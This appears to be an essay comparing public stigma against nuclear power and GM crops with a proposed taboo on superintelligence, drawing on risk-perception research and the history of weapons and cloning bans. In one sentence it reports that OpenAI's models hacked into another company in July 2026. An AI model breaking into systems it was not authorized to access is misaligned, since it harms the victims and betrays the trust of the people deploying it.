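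MASIPAG also says that children lack vitamins because their families are poor, and that Golden Rice would encourage them to live on a single crop, according to Navdanya International's *Defend our rice*. Safety tests cannot settle these arguments either, though they can settle the health claims that the network also makes. The Court of Appeals justified the ban by citing "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties" about risk. That doubt about safety is the part of the opponents' case that the national academy rejects.

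### Distrust as evidence about risk

Very few people can inspect a reactor or test a seed. They depend on what operators and regulators tell them, so it matters how often those bodies give a false all-clear. Suppose that one reactor in ten has a serious fault. If its operator finds and admits 95% of such faults and reports no false ones, an all-clear reduces the chance of a fault from 10% to about half a percent. If the operator admits only half of them, an all-clear reduces it to only about 5%. With these invented numbers, someone who learns that a company has hidden faults can reasonably believe its reactors are about ten times as dangerous as the company implies.

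Misconduct can also raise the risk directly, because a company that hides a crack has probably not repaired it. Suspicion can lower the risk, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes whatever safety culture the American nuclear industry had to protesters who taught themselves to find faults in particular plants.

The argument has limits, because ten times a very small risk may still be small. People can also check sources that the institution they distrust does not control, such as death records or foreign regulators. Food-safety agencies in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States all evaluated Golden Rice positively, and someone who distrusts Philippine officials would need another reason to dismiss their findings.

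The subject of the misconduct also matters. In July 2026 England's High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in relaxing its rules on gene-edited crops, because officials had misinformed a minister about his powers. The Ecologist's *Gene editing regulations ruled unlawful* presents the judgment as casting doubt on the policy. The judgment is a good reason to check what those officials say about labelling, but very weak evidence that a gene-edited tomato will hurt anyone.

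Distrust also isn't evidence if it comes from the fear it is supposed to justify. The students near Diablo Canyon who supported nuclear power trusted officials more, but they may have done so because they already liked nuclear power. The cracked equipment at Fukushima is evidence about risk, while a poll showing that people distrust the industry is evidence only to the extent that they have heard about such problems.

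### Deserved fears and decisive ones

Whether a fear was deserved and whether it had much effect are independent questions. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made an additive for petrol. The newspapers were alarmed, several places banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales. Sales resumed in 1926, and Americans burned leaded petrol for another half-century. The fear was entirely justified and achieved almost nothing. The first vaccine against Lyme disease had the opposite fate. It went on sale in the United States in 1998, some recipients blamed it for their arthritis, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2002 because so few people wanted it. Regulators had found no good evidence that it caused arthritis. (It was also expensive and needed three doses, so the fear was probably not the only reason.)

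People combine these views in different ways. Stone thinks activists did little to delay Golden Rice, but he also argued, against them, that the crop deserved a chance. Ramana thinks the public's suspicion was justified and held reactors back. Greenpeace called the 2024 ruling a "monumental win", which is hard to reconcile with Stone's view that opponents were not the problem.

### What the two views imply for AI

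If stigma was a minor cause, people who predict that a taboo on superintelligence will wreck useful AI lose their two main precedents, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The taboo could still be harmful. The failure of a technology because it was too expensive, or because the crops grew badly, is little evidence of what a strong taboo does to a technology that is cheap and works well.

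Refuting this view would require showing that fear stopped projects that would otherwise have paid for themselves. Zwentendorf looks like one, and a few dozen similar cases would be hard to dismiss. The equivalent for AI would be hospitals giving up a scan-reading program after a wave of warnings about extinction, even though its price and accuracy had not changed.

If suspicion was deserved, AI companies should expect people to judge them by their conduct. Quieter warnings would not help much, but outside inspection and prompt disclosure of accidents might. A survey could test this view by describing two otherwise identical companies, one with a long record of honest disclosure and one that had hidden its failures. If people trusted the first no more than the second, the view would be hard to defend.

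Deserved distrust can still be overbroad. When OpenAI's models hacked into another company in July 2026, OpenAI's customers gained a good reason to question what OpenAI says about its systems. A clinic that uses another firm's software to read mammograms gained much less reason to distrust that software, unless it runs on OpenAI's models.

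## The view that a superintelligence taboo can stay narrow

Most people who want superintelligence banned say clinics should keep their mammogram software, and think a ban with the right scope would allow this. Several earlier bans, on weapons and on cloning, left useful related technologies mostly alone.

### The terms of the Statement

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released it on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatories, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Tens of thousands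 of people have signed since. A preamble says that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity" and defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

Neither condition for lifting the ban has a defined test. Consensus is a less demanding standard than proof, but nobody has said who would measure it or how many dissenting scientists would be enough to keep the ban in place. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, says it is not a ban in the usual sense and only asks for adequate safety measures. On that reading, it resembles the rules for new medicines.

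The institute's press release is more explicit about which AI should remain allowed. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) writes that the signatories are not asking to slow AI development and want controllable tools for problems in health, energy and education. But the release also shows how easily the meaning of "superintelligence" can shift. It defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, so a system that beat everyone at 60% of tasks and failed at the rest would count under the release but not under the Statement. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another signatory, says he wants AI that helps to cure diseases, but then complains of AI that grooms children and serves advertisements, and says this is what companies mean by superintelligence. Those are complaints about existing chatbots.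 If a signatory uses the word this broadly in the launch publicity, people who have never read the Statement may use it even more broadly.

### Aguirre's tools

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), the physicist who runs the institute, tries to define which AI should stay. He rates systems on autonomy (how far they act without oversight), generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and intelligence (how well they do them). He would prevent anyone from building full artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that reaches top human level on all three. He uses "tool AI" for systems that lack at least one of these properties or stay under guaranteed human control. A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own but does only one job. A program that answers questions on any subject can be general and highly capable without taking any action. AlphaFold,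 which predicts the shapes of proteins, is better than any person at its task, and Aguirre says that training it took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

He would enforce the distinction partly through liability. If a system combined all three properties, its developer would have to pay for any harm it caused, however careful the developer had been. If the system lacked any of them, a victim would normally have to show that the developer was at fault. The maker of a mammogram program would face roughly the same law as now, while a company building an autonomous digital scientist would risk financial ruin. He would also cap computation as a backstop.

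Aguirre admits that it is difficult to draw hard lines around AGI. Pushing one property very high tends to raise the others, and it may be easy to turn a capable general system into an autonomous one. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost". He also does not think that every narrow tool is safe, and would give an expert virology program stricter scrutiny even if it only answered questions.

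The overlap between the AI products people use at work and the systems Aguirre wants to prevent has grown since he wrote. In March 2025 he could say that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, but companies now routinely sell general-purpose models as agents that write and run software with little supervision. He also objects to other kinds of AI. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he criticizes the race to build AI that captures people's attention and emotional attachment. He may be right about such products, but a taboo that covered them would not be limited to superintelligence.

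### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe the danger more starkly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares wants an international ban on AI research "toward superintelligence", according to the notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)*.

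*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats nuclear power as a lesson in engineering. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, reports that the book lists Chernobyl beside leaded petrol among catastrophic risks that people minimized and ignored. According to *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, it also compares AI with reactors whose behaviour was hard to understand at the time. Neither comparison is an argument against nuclear electricity. But a reader who encounters reactors in the book mainly as a source of disasters gets the association that supporters of nuclear power complain about.

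*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a book review in Reason, quotes the book's claim that its proposed measures "won't make much of a difference in most people's daily lives". The reviewer replies that the measures would ban research into a general-purpose technology that already improves health and productivity. Both statements could be true, because people could keep using the programs they have while better ones never arrived. The book's proposals would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI techniques, and developers of small medical models use such research too.

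In *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky considered exempting from a ban any AI trained only on problems in biology, without text from the internet, but said he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the ban. This is consistent with his belief that superintelligence would kill everyone, but it means he would accept a broader ban, one that also stopped useful AI, if a narrow one were harder to achieve.

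### Four earlier lines

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows or bans work on germs according to its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Vaccine research flourished under this rule, and by 1986 doctors had a genetically engineered vaccine against hepatitis B. The rule was much worse at stopping weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded a secret programme, partly inside institutes that looked civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The treaty has no inspectors, and a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant from outside.

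Useful research paid more when governments tightened control. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, Congress imposed new security rules on laboratories that held dangerous germs. Research on anthrax and Ebola then yielded fewer papers for each dollar spent. (A sudden flood of money into the field may explain part of the drop.)

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a test of purpose with limits on quantity and with inspections. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but manufacturers also need it for mattress foam and spectacle lenses. A factory may make thousands of tonnes of it if its government declares the plant and lets inspectors in. Sarin and other nerve agents have almost no civilian use, so a country may keep no more than a tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, for research,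 medicine and protection. American chemical manufacturers lobbied for the treaty, and it did not noticeably harm their industry. By 2023 governments had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Enforcement was weakest for the chemicals that the treaty restricts least. Chlorine, which waterworks use to purify drinking water, is not on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals, and international investigators found that the Syrian air force had dropped it on Syrian towns.

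Britain's ban on human cloning targeted a single act. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, Britain made it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman's womb, but allowed licensed scientists to clone embryos for cell research. No cloned human birth has been confirmed. Germany, by contrast, forbids both kinds of cloning, and the US House of Representatives voted twice to do the same, though the Senate never agreed. Fear of cloned babies was only part of the reason. Many opponents objected to the research because it destroyed embryos, which a cloned birth would not require. In 2006 and 2007, Japanese scientists largely rescued the field by turning ordinary cells into something close to embryonic ones. The ban on cloned babies was also easy to obey, because cloning rarely worked (Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts) and few parents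 wanted a clone.

Europeans who refused GM maize in the late 1990s kept injecting GM insulin, although no treaty separates the two. In 1982 American regulators had approved insulin from bacteria that carry the human insulin gene, and it gradually replaced insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. People distinguished between insulin and maize by the type of product and by what they gained from it. A person with diabetes may die without insulin, whereas a shopper who refuses GM maize can eat other maize. Manufacturers also keep the bacteria in vats, away from fields. The stigma does not extend to all food, since American cheesemakers mostly use an enzyme from GM microbes and few shoppers seem to know or mind.

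Even genetically modified (GM) insulin faced obstacles at first. The German company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make it in Frankfurt, but a court halted the project in 1989, and production began only in 1998. Meanwhile, German patients used imported GM insulin. The distinction between GM medicines and GM crops now looks obvious, but it took more than a decade to settle in Germany, and it left GM crops stigmatized, including potentially useful ones.

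### A broad stigma on purpose

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has a different aim. In his May 2023 essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, he forecasts the backlash but declines to say whether it would be good. But he told readers that he would probably go on to argue for it as a strategy, and that he was planning more essays on actively stigmatizing AI.

Miller imagines the public treating AI researchers like arms dealers or convicted sex offenders. Landlords would turn them away, investors would sell shares in any company that owns an AI laboratory, and lawyers, caterers and janitors would refuse to work for it. He calls this moral contagion, and his plan depends on it. He expects the anger to start with lost jobs, sexual chatbots and violent misuse, all of which can come from AI far short of superintelligence. He grants that narrow AI has clearer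 benefits than AGI, but people who boycott "AI companies" are unlikely to check which kind of model each one builds.

Miller favors such breadth because he thinks international regulation is probably impossible without strong moral feeling behind it. If people thought AGI research was evil, they would report colleagues and neighbours who did it, and governments would need less surveillance. This is plausible, but most people cannot tell an AGI project from any other AI project, so they would report other AI projects too. The title of Yudkowsky's essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, points to the alternative. A law can contain exemptions that courts can apply.

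Miller's own examples also weaken his argument. He cites chemical weapons and human cloning as cases in which moral disgust made a ban fairly easy, yet chemists and cell biologists remained respectable. His examples of stigma against whole fields are behaviour genetics and intelligence research, which he thinks political hostility crushed despite their great promise. He exaggerates the damage, since by 2022 geneticists had published a study of educational attainment using DNA from about three million people. But if he is right that society lost large benefits, the stigma he proposes for AI could do the same kind of harm.

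### What made the lines hold

Improving spectacle lenses does not produce sarin, and improving insulin does not produce genetically modified maize, so governments and consumers could reject sarin or the maize without holding back lenses or insulin. Germ research is the closest to an exception, because work on defence can also teach people how to attack, and the line between permitted and forbidden work did least there to stop determined cheating. Superintelligence resembles germ research more than the other cases, since it may develop from today's models. A rule based on purpose would not help either, because on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a superintelligence built to cure cancer would be as deadly as one built for war.

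Limits on quantity work better for chemicals than they would for AI. A tonne of sarin stays equally deadly from year to year, but better methods get more out of the same amount of computation each year, so Aguirre expects that a cap on computation might have to fall. The cloning ban also had the advantage that almost nobody stood to make money by breaking it, whereas AI companies expect enormous profits from superintelligence. The more people try to evade a ban, the more ordinary research its enforcers will have to watch.

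Useful AI does have users who would defend it. Chemical manufacturers helped to shape the treaty that regulated them, and patients who needed insulin had little sympathy for objections to how companies made it. LSD had no comparable group of defenders. Psychiatrists gave it to thousands of patients in the 1950s and 1960s, and the 1971 treaty that restricted it exempted research, but the research still nearly stopped for two decades. Stricter rules for drug trials and disappointing results had already set it back. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and hospitals would defend software that finds tumours, but far fewer people would defend a program that tests other models for dangerous behaviour.

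A taboo on superintelligence could therefore probably spare products that people already rely on and single-purpose programs like AlphaFold. The next general-purpose model is a harder case because, even if its developer wants only a better coding assistant, nobody can reliably tell before training how far the model's abilities will extend.

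## How risk research explains stigma

Predicting how far a fear will spread requires knowing how people judge technologies they cannot inspect themselves. Psychologists have measured such judgments since the 1970s, mostly for nuclear power and chemicals. Their work helps explain why some hazards frighten people far out of proportion to their usual death toll, and how one accident can hurt businesses that had nothing to do with it.

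### Dread and unfamiliarity

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues began their psychometric studies by asking members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, to rate 30 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on many scales. The scales included whether people choose the risk or others impose it on them, whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or only with dread. The researchers later added students and other groups.

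Many of these scales overlap. People who call a hazard uncontrollable usually also call it fatal, catastrophic and involuntary, so a researcher who knows one rating can guess the others. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, finds such groups of scales and replaces each with a single score. Two scores, dread and unfamiliarity, account for most of the differences between hazards. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, invisible, slow to cause harm and poorly understood by scientists.

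In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) plotted 81 hazards by dread and unfamiliarity. Reactor accidents and radioactive waste were high on both. Diagnostic X-rays were fairly unfamiliar but not dreaded, although they can damage cells in much the same way as nuclear waste. Genetic engineering, listed as DNA technology, was near the top for unfamiliarity but only somewhat above the middle for dread, at a time when no shop sold GM food.

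League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the original 30 hazards, while a panel of risk experts ranked it 20th. X-rays ranked seventh among the experts but 22nd among League members. League members and students ranked nuclear power first because they feared an exceptionally bad year, even though they estimated that it killed fewer Americans in an average year than any of the other hazards.

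The plot uses the average ratings of small groups, so it shows that the typical participant dreaded reactors more than X-rays, but it is much less useful for predicting which participants did.

### What an accident tells people

A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the families involved, but a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory may alarm a whole country. Slovic explains the difference by an accident's "signal value", meaning what it seems to reveal about future risk. People think they understand trains, but they take a reactor accident as a sign that the experts do not understand reactors and that something worse may follow.

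It can be reasonable to revise a risk estimate more after an accident in a new technology than after one in a familiar technology. Suppose that engineers expect one serious accident in 10,000 reactor-years and critics expect one in 500. Someone who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the critics are right should raise that to about 46% if one accident happens in the first 500 reactor-years. The same person would learn very little from another train crash, because railways have more than a century of records.

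Official statements also have signal value. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives the example of regulators who announce that a contaminant in drinking water poses a very low risk compared with other risks. Residents may conclude that the regulators do not care about the people it will harm.

### From an accident to lost sales

Kasperson and colleagues wanted to know why events that experts consider minor sometimes do great economic damage. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which everyone who passes on a message strengthens some parts and weakens others.

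The process begins with an event, which may be an accident, a leak or only a report of one. News organizations then decide how much attention to give it. After someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982 and killed seven people, newspapers and magazines ran more than 125,000 stories about the poisonings. Kasperson and colleagues think that heavy coverage can raise fear even if the stories are accurate and balanced. Public disputes between experts, dramatic details and words with frightening associations raise it further. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor increased people's fear.

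Friends and neighbours also pass the news on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an earlier experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk sounded greater as they retold it. In their own version of the experiment, messages became more negative with each person, especially when people dread the topic.

Institutions respond to the event and to the public's alarm. They may order recalls, write new rules or hold hearings, which give reporters more to cover. Officials can also shape what people hear before reporters are involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and water, where public concern was greatest, although it knew that people also breathed in significant amounts from leaded petrol. The public therefore heard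 about contaminated food and water but not about exposure through the air.

Finally, people avoid the product or the place, and somebody loses money. Johnson & Johnson, which made Tylenol, lost more than $1 billion. The losses may also reach competitors. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were pleased until worldwide consumption of the cheese, whoever made it, fell by more than 25%. (Some of these losses are short-lived. Tylenol won back most of its customers within about a year, after the company introduced packaging that showed signs of tampering.)

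The public's response can increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and Kasperson and colleagues say that these are by far the riskiest stages of operation. People can also underreact, and the same researchers give the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Many homeowners never test for radon, which is evidence that radiation doesn't always frighten people. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) nevertheless singles out low-level radiation as a case where minor events provoke strong public concern.

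Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling" and doubted that it could yet predict which events would cause trouble. Their caution was justified, because a framework in which every participant can either strengthen or weaken a message can describe almost any outcome once it is known.

### Unnatural events and bad feelings

In *Technological Stigma*, a 1995 article in *American Scientist*, Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Slovic gave a more specific account of what stigmatized things have in common. People dread the hazard and did not choose it. Its harm seems to fall unfairly on certain people, such as children or a town that stores everyone else's waste. Nobody knows how large the harm will be or how long it will last. Something has violated people's sense of what is right or natural, like crude oil on a clean beach, and the people in charge look incompetent or dishonest.

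Nuclear waste has every feature on the list. GM crops have several, since shoppers often cannot tell whether they are eating GM food and many think it unnatural. The list is worse at explaining why people accept some things that fit it. Car exhaust harms children who did not choose to breathe it, and carmakers have cheated on emissions tests, but few people shun cars.

The affect heuristic may explain part of the difference. It is the habit of judging a technology by how one feels about it instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. Someone who feels bad about nuclear power tends to rate its risks as high and its benefits as low. In practice, riskier technologies more often have greater benefits, because people have little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless.

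Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested the idea in experiments published in 2000. The higher students rated the benefits of something, the lower they tended to rate its risks, and this pattern was stronger when they had to answer quickly. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people information about only the risk or only the benefit of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although they had read nothing about the risk.

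The second result can also be explained without the affect heuristic, since readers may assume that society would not get large benefits from a technology unless somebody had made it safe. The effect of time pressure is harder to explain that way, because people in a hurry have less opportunity to make such inferences. If the affect heuristic is right, stigma also leads people to underestimate what they lose by avoiding a technology, because those who dread it will think its benefits are small.

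### Las Vegas and Rocky Flats

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, as the only site to investigate for a national repository for high-level nuclear waste. In *Perceived Risk, Stigma, and Potential Economic Impacts*, Slovic, Layman and colleagues (1991) asked whether the repository would drive away tourists, retirees and businesses. In a national survey, 41% of people said that a repository 100 miles away would make a place less desirable for a convention, and 73% said it would make a place less desirable for raising a family. But the researchers distrusted these answers, because people are bad at predicting what they will do years later.

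They turned to word associations instead. In 1988 they telephoned about 400 residents of Phoenix, Arizona, and asked for the first six thoughts that came to mind about each of four cities, including Las Vegas. Respondents scored their own thoughts from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive), and then ranked the cities as places for a holiday. A second sample in Phoenix did the same for four states. A third sample, of about 400 business executives across the country, ranked cities as places to open or expand a business.

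Adding up the scores identified a person's favourite holiday city 55% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It identified the executives' first choice 47% of the time. People might have scored their thoughts to match their preferences, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 150 young adults in Oregon and had other people do the scoring. The highest total then matched the favourite 66% of the time.

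The researchers also checked where people had actually gone, reaching about 260 of the original 802 Phoenix residents after 16 to 18 months. They estimated that people with the worst image of a state had a 7% chance of having taken a holiday there since the first survey, compared with 61% for people with the best image. These figures do not show that the images caused the trips, because something else could have caused both. For example, someone with a sister in San Diego may think fondly of California and also have a reason to go there.

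When people thought about an underground nuclear waste store, they thought overwhelmingly of danger, death and pollution. The researchers also had to show that people would come to associate Las Vegas with these things, but their evidence for this was weaker. Of more than 1,500 thoughts about the city, only two concerned nuclear waste or the nearby nuclear weapons test site. In both Phoenix samples, fewer than a quarter of people knew where the government planned to put the waste.

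Nevada as a whole had more of a nuclear reputation. About 10% of people mentioned something nuclear when they heard the state's name, and their scores for Nevada added up to 0.18 on average, against 2.56 for everyone else. Slovic and colleagues took this as a sign that the test site had already stigmatized the state. But much of the gap may arise because the total includes the nuclear thought itself. Replacing one mildly pleasant thought with one scored −2 lowers a total by about 2.4 points, so the gap could appear even if the bomb tests hadn't made anyone's other thoughts about Nevada more negative. People who mentioned the tests also ranked the state lower for holidays, which is better evidence of harm.

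In 1989, FBI agents looking for evidence of environmental crimes raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. Flynn and colleagues analysed newspaper coverage from the following six years and surveyed residents of the Denver area. They concluded that social amplification reasonably explained how news of the raid led to public fear, and how that fear led people to avoid property near the plant.

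The study covered one plant and had no comparison site, and its survey recorded what people said, not actual sale prices. A buyer who avoided the area in 1990 may have been reacting to the news coverage, but the coverage was about real contamination. Plutonium had escaped onto nearby land, and the company that ran the plant pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992. Homeowners sued, and in 2016 the plant's former operators agreed to pay $375 million.

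### Metz's objection

William Metz, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, thought the predicted losses were not appearing. In *Potential negative impacts of nuclear activities on local economies* (Metz, 1994), he accepted that surveys had found widespread dread, but complained that opponents of waste sites were using it as "a powerful, emotional obstacle". Las Vegas was booming, and he saw no sign that people or businesses had moved away from weapons plants such as Rocky Flats and Hanford.

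The reply to Metz from Slovic and colleagues was strongest where it checked his facts. Metz had written that 12% of a Phoenix sample wanted to be "as far away as possible" from a waste store. Only one person out of 402 had used that phrase, and it was given as a word association, not as a statement about where that person wanted to live. Metz had also doubted that fear of a reactor accident makes people move. But during the Three Mile Island accident, after the governor suggested that pregnant women and young children leave, 144,000 people left, 39% of everyone within 15 miles.

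Their defence of the Nevada forecast was weaker. They said they had never predicted a specific loss, and that losses would come only if accidents or scandals fixed the repository in people's minds, so good years in Las Vegas could hardly count against the theory. The government later halted the project before any waste arrived, so nobody learned whether the losses would have come. *Are Fear and Stigmatization Likely, and How Do They Matter?* (2001), a review of this research, reports a consensus among social scientists that nobody could quantify the likely losses and that more research would probably not change this.

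Both sides had backers with a stake in the findings. Nevada, which opposed the repository, paid for much of the stigma research, and Argonne belongs to the Department of Energy, which was supposed to build the repository.

House prices are a better test because buyers have to pay for their preferences. Metz and Clark studied them in *The Effect of Decisions About Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (1997). In related work with two colleagues that year, they found that neither the reactors nor the stored waste had significantly lowered prices near two Californian plants. Kishore Gawande and Hank Jenkins-Smith reported a different result in 2001, after trains began carrying spent fuel through South Carolina. In Charleston County, houses beside the route lost about 3% of their value compared with houses five miles away. They found no such loss in Aiken County, which has a large nuclear weapons plant.

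These results are compatible with widespread fear. Suppose a town near a reactor has 1,000 houses for sale and 20,000 families are looking for a home in the region. If 90% of them refuse to live near a reactor, 2,000 families are still willing to buy, and prices may hardly fall. People who live near reactors also tend to like them better than others do. In the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), the psychologist Nick Pidgeon attributes this to visible local benefits and trust in the plant's managers, though he adds that worries persist and can resurface. Metz was therefore right that a survey showing dread does not predict a local slump. But stable house prices do not show that the dread was insincere, and they are little help in predicting how a frightened majority would vote on a new plant.

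### Avoidance and error

Word associations and ratings are a good way to find out what people want to avoid, but they cannot show whether people are wrong to avoid it. A survey near a leaking waste dump might produce the same list of frightening words as a survey near a sound one.

Comparing the public with experts also does not show whether the public is mistaken. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths a hazard causes each year, while the public also cared whether people had chosen the risk and whether it could kill thousands at once. Someone who would pay more to prevent one accident with 1,000 deaths than 1,000 accidents with one death each has made no factual mistake unless they also wrongly believe that the large accident is likely. Detecting that mistake requires an estimate of the odds from outside the survey.

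Kasperson and colleagues go further and deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. If they mean this literally, critics cannot use their framework to say that the public overreacted, because that judgment requires an estimate of the risk that is independent of the public's reaction. Their own examples depend on such outside measurements. They can call the public too relaxed about radon only because other scientists have estimated how many people it kills.

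After the first news reports of the Goiânia radiation accident, the prices of clothes and other goods from the city fell by 40% and stayed low for 30 to 45 days. There is reason to think shoppers were mistaken to avoid these goods, because nobody found contamination in them. A survey measuring the shoppers' disgust could not have shown whether the clothes were safe.

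## How dread of weapons and accidents reached nuclear power

The shoppers who avoided clothes from Goiânia were reacting to fresh news of an accident, but fear of nuclear power has a much longer history. The fullest account is *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012) by Spencer Weart, a physicist turned historian. He argues that people attributed magical powers to radiation long before anyone split an atom, that hydrogen bomb tests made those ideas frightening, and that campaigners later extended the fear to reactors. Weart wants more reactors because they emit little carbon, and some reviewers think he takes opponents of nuclear power too lightly.

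### Halos and death rays

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity a few months later. Weart explains in Pethokoukis's interview *My chat (+transcript) with Spencer Weart on the history of nuclear energy* that people already attached great meaning to rays. Painters gave saints halos, villagers feared the evil eye, and astrologers thought rays from the stars shaped human lives. Physicists then found that radioactive elements turn into other elements, much as alchemists had tried to turn lead into gold.

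Radium treated some skin cancers, and enthusiasts thought it could cure almost anything. Writers imagined a "White City" with nearly free atomic power and an "Empty City" destroyed by that same power, according to North Coast Journal's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*. H. G. Wells put both ideas into a 1914 novel, in which atomic bombs wreck civilization and the survivors build a better one. In a 1936 film, Boris Karloff played a scientist who glows in the dark after an overdose of radiation and kills people by touching them. Despite such stories, Weart thinks the public generally felt positive about radiation before 1945.

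Old stories alone cannot explain the later fear of nuclear power. Stories about electricity also had mad scientists, and electricity killed people in its early years, but people still wired their houses.

### Hiroshima and fallout

The bombing of Hiroshima made the stories real. Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* recounts that a radio broadcaster said on the day of the attack, "For all we know we have created a Frankenstein." But Weart dates the sharpest rise in fear to 1954, according to a review of his book *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* by the historian of science Gordin (2012). In March of that year, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

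Hydrogen bombs changed what people had to fear. They could be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so a child in the suburbs could no longer expect to survive by hiding under a desk. They also produced far more fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion throws into the wind. Fallout from the Bikini test reached the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles away. Its 23 crew members fell ill, and one died within months. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955 and how strontium-90, which collects in bones, turned up in American wheat and milk in 1959. *Cold War, Apocalypse and Peaceful Atoms* (Nehring, 2004), a study of the British and West German campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports that the share of West Germans who blamed radioactivity for the weather rose from 59% in June 1956 to 68% in October.

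Weart says the campaigners' main fear was nuclear war, but they focused on fallout because it reached everyone's backyard. They therefore had to argue that very small doses matter. If one unit of radiation kills a person, a millionth of a unit given to each of a million people might kill one of them or none. Weart says scientists who hated the bomb decided to treat such doses as harmful although the evidence was uncertain.

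This is a little unfair to the campaigners against bomb tests. The bodies that set radiation limits also assume that risk is proportional to dose, so that even a small dose carries some risk. An expert committee of the US National Academies endorsed that assumption again in 2006.

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology. According to Big Think's *The Historic Roots, and Impacts, of Our Nuclear Fear*, Weart thinks Eisenhower wanted to contain the public's growing fear. The speech came three months before the *Lucky Dragon* accident, so it was a response to fear of the bomb itself, not to the later fallout scare. The British, French and Soviet governments also promoted reactors, nuclear ships and seeds improved by radiation.

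Weart says that the hydrogen bomb overwhelmed this optimism. Nehring's evidence suggests that the campaign was more successful than Weart implies, because even people who marched against nuclear weapons in Britain and West Germany increasingly saw civilian nuclear energy as a sign of peace to come. Boyer finds something similar in the United States, where the programme gained momentum only in the mid-1960s. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, promised cheap power, medical wonders and plentiful food. In a 1967 speech he said, without mentioning weapons, that people need not fear their nuclear future.

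Boyer thinks such promises helped to mute the fear of bombs. If he is right, good feelings about reactors at first made weapons seem less terrible, the reverse of the spillover Weart emphasizes. For at least a decade after the *Lucky Dragon* incident, most people seem either to have thought of the two technologies separately or to have let their liking for reactors soften their view of weapons.

### From test bans to reactors

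In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. The arms race continued, but the fallout mostly stopped, and so did the protests. Boyer reports that in 1959, 64% of Americans called war, especially nuclear war, the country's most urgent problem, and in 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 came.

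Some of the campaigners then turned to reactors. Weart says that the new movement largely reused the old arguments about low doses and involved many of the same people and organizations. This is the most concrete part of his account, because an organization with members, speakers and leaflets on radiation can change its target without any change in mass psychology.

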